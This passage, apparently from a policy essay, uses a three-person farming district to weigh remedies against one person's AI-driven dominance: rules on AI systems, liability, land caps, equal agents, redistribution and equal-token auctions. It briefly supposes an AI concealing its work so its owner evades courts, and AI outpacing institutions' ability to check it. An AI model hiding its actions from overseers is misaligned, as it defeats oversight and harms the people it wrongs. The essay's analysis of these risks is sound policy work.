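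Someone would also have to choose the weights for an AI that overrides its users. If one company supplied AIs to the whole district and set those weights, it could decide who got land without owning any. That might be more power than Ada has, and even a well-meaning company could make mistakes that harm the district.

A loyal AI can still have limits. Ada can use an AI that refuses to break into Ben's computers for everything else, but she can't rely on one that secretly gives him part of her harvest. So the most defensible arrangement seems to be an AI that serves its owner within rules that apply to everybody. But this protects Ben and Cal only as far as the rules do, and most rules allow Ada to outbid them.

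### Rules and liability

Rules and liability undermine premise 3 by making it worthwhile for Ada to leave other people's property alone. Suppose her AI could divert a stream, which would gain her 20 and cost Ben 30. If a court always made her pay for his loss, she would leave the stream where it is. But if the AI conceals its work so well that Ben can prove his case only one time in ten, she expects to pay only 3. The court would then have to award more than 200 to deter her.

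Korinek and Balwit recommend applying some rules to AI systems directly as well as to their operators. Ada might ignore a law against deceiving sellers, but she couldn't use her AI to deceive them if it refused. Compliance can also be easier to check. It was hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased, but a regulator can test a lending algorithm on thousands of applications. Korinek and Balwit also suggest requiring impact assessments for some AI systems, much as governments require environmental assessments for new roads.

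A rule can also target premise 2 by limiting how much one person may own. A limit of 40 hectares would leave 50 for Ben and Cal however rich or strong Ada became, if someone could enforce it. The limit would also stop her from using land that nobody else wanted. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans for activities that are harmful only in excess, partly because the revenue can go to the people who bear the harm.

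### Comparable agents for everyone

Giving Ben and Cal agents as good as Ada's targets premise 1. If AI raises all three incomes to 1,000, rent rises to 10 per hectare and each person again has 30 hectares. Each also has 700 left for other things, compared with 280 when only Ada has the AI and transfers equalise their incomes at 400.

This assumes that Ada's AI earned its extra 900 by producing something new. If it earned the money by getting better deals at other people's expense, then agents of equal ability would cancel out each other's gains once everyone had one, as in the race for the post. Everyone would be back at 100, minus the price of the AI.

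Russell imagines that everyone could in principle have an organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal, but adds that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology. Access to the same model also isn't enough if Ada can afford a thousand copies and Ben only one, because the number of agents matters as well as their quality, as Sharp and colleagues stress. Some goods stay scarce however many agents people have. Equal agents would give Ada, Ben and Cal the same chance of getting the lakeside house, but two of them would still go without it.

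### Redistribution

Redistribution also undermines premise 1 when Ada's dominance comes from money. She keeps the better AI but can't outbid her neighbours by as much. Redistribution doesn't help against an AI that can take land by force.

When Ada's AI drove up rents in the earlier example, landowners became richer but tenants didn't. If the district gave Cal some land before the rents rose, he would receive the higher rents automatically. To match that, an income transfer would have to grow as rents rose, and someone would have to approve each increase. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, which strengthens the case for transferring ownership. But Cal could sell his land early for too little, especially if Ada's AI were advising him.

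*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes equalising purchasing power only for certain goods. It adapts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, which their AI agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The aim is to pass Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that nobody prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

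Suppose the district owns 90 hectares and 300 hours of computing time, and gives Ada, Ben and Cal 100 tokens each. They bid according to their tastes:

| | Tokens for land | Tokens for computing | Hectares | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 80 | 12 | 160 |
| Ben | 80 | 20 | 48 | 40 |
| Cal | 50 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The bids for each good add up to 150 tokens, so a hectare costs about 1.67 tokens and an hour costs 0.5. Ben has four times as much land as Ada, but she doesn't envy him because she could have bought the same share with her own 100 tokens and chose something else. If Ada had 1,000 tokens and divided them in the same proportions, she would get about 55 hectares and 276 hours, while Ben would get 22 hectares and 7 hours. He would then prefer her share to his, so the auction would fail the test.

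*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that equal budgets don't remove every advantage. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly. If only Ada's AI can tell which fields are fertile, a neighbour with the same tastes will pay as much as she does for worse land, and will envy her once he finds out. Her AI may also get more out of each hour of computing. That wouldn't violate the envy test if the hour would be worth no more to Ben, but it would still put her further ahead.

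People without agents can do even worse. If Cal has no agent and his tokens go unused, Ada gets 18 hectares, Ben gets 72 and Cal gets none. To prevent this, the district would need to bid for him or reserve a share. It would also have to stop Ada from buying other people's tokens with ordinary money, or her wealth would again affect how much land she gets. But a ban could hurt Cal if he needed cash more than land. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses human oversight of such exchanges.

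### Who could enforce the remedies

The auction can divide only what the district owns. If Ada already owns 75 hectares, someone first has to get land or money from her, and whether anyone can depends on the kind of dominance she has.

If Ada is only rich, a government can still tax her and a court can still fine her. Her land is easier to tax than her AI's earnings, because she can't hide land or move it abroad. But she could use the AI to influence officials and voters, so a tax that is legally possible may never pass. The government could also require AI companies to sell Ben and Cal comparable agents, which wouldn't require Ada's cooperation unless she owned the leading company.

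In that case, she could also remove any rules built into her AI. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement more generally. He worries that someone who wants to take over the world could deploy an AI without the safeguards, and compares the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to contain.

If the AI is more capable than the authorities, they may also fail to notice what it does. Perrier defines a superintelligent economy as one in which some AI exceeds institutions' capacity to check what it does and respond, by a set margin. A tax office in such an economy could receive consistent accounts and still collect the wrong amount. Thompson's sanctions have the same weakness, because people can't punish a theft they haven't discovered. Ben and Cal's agents could help with detection, as Hanson suggests, but only if they were nearly as capable as Ada's.

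If Ada can defeat the government, all three remedies depend on her consent or on an alliance strong enough to stop her. She can ignore a court, seize Ben's computers and take back any money the district gives him. Even Cal's title to his land is worthless if she controls the land registry. The district would therefore have to act while it was still stronger than she was. Acting early is also easier politically, because giving Cal a share of public land takes nothing from Ada. Once she owns that land, the district would have to take it from her.
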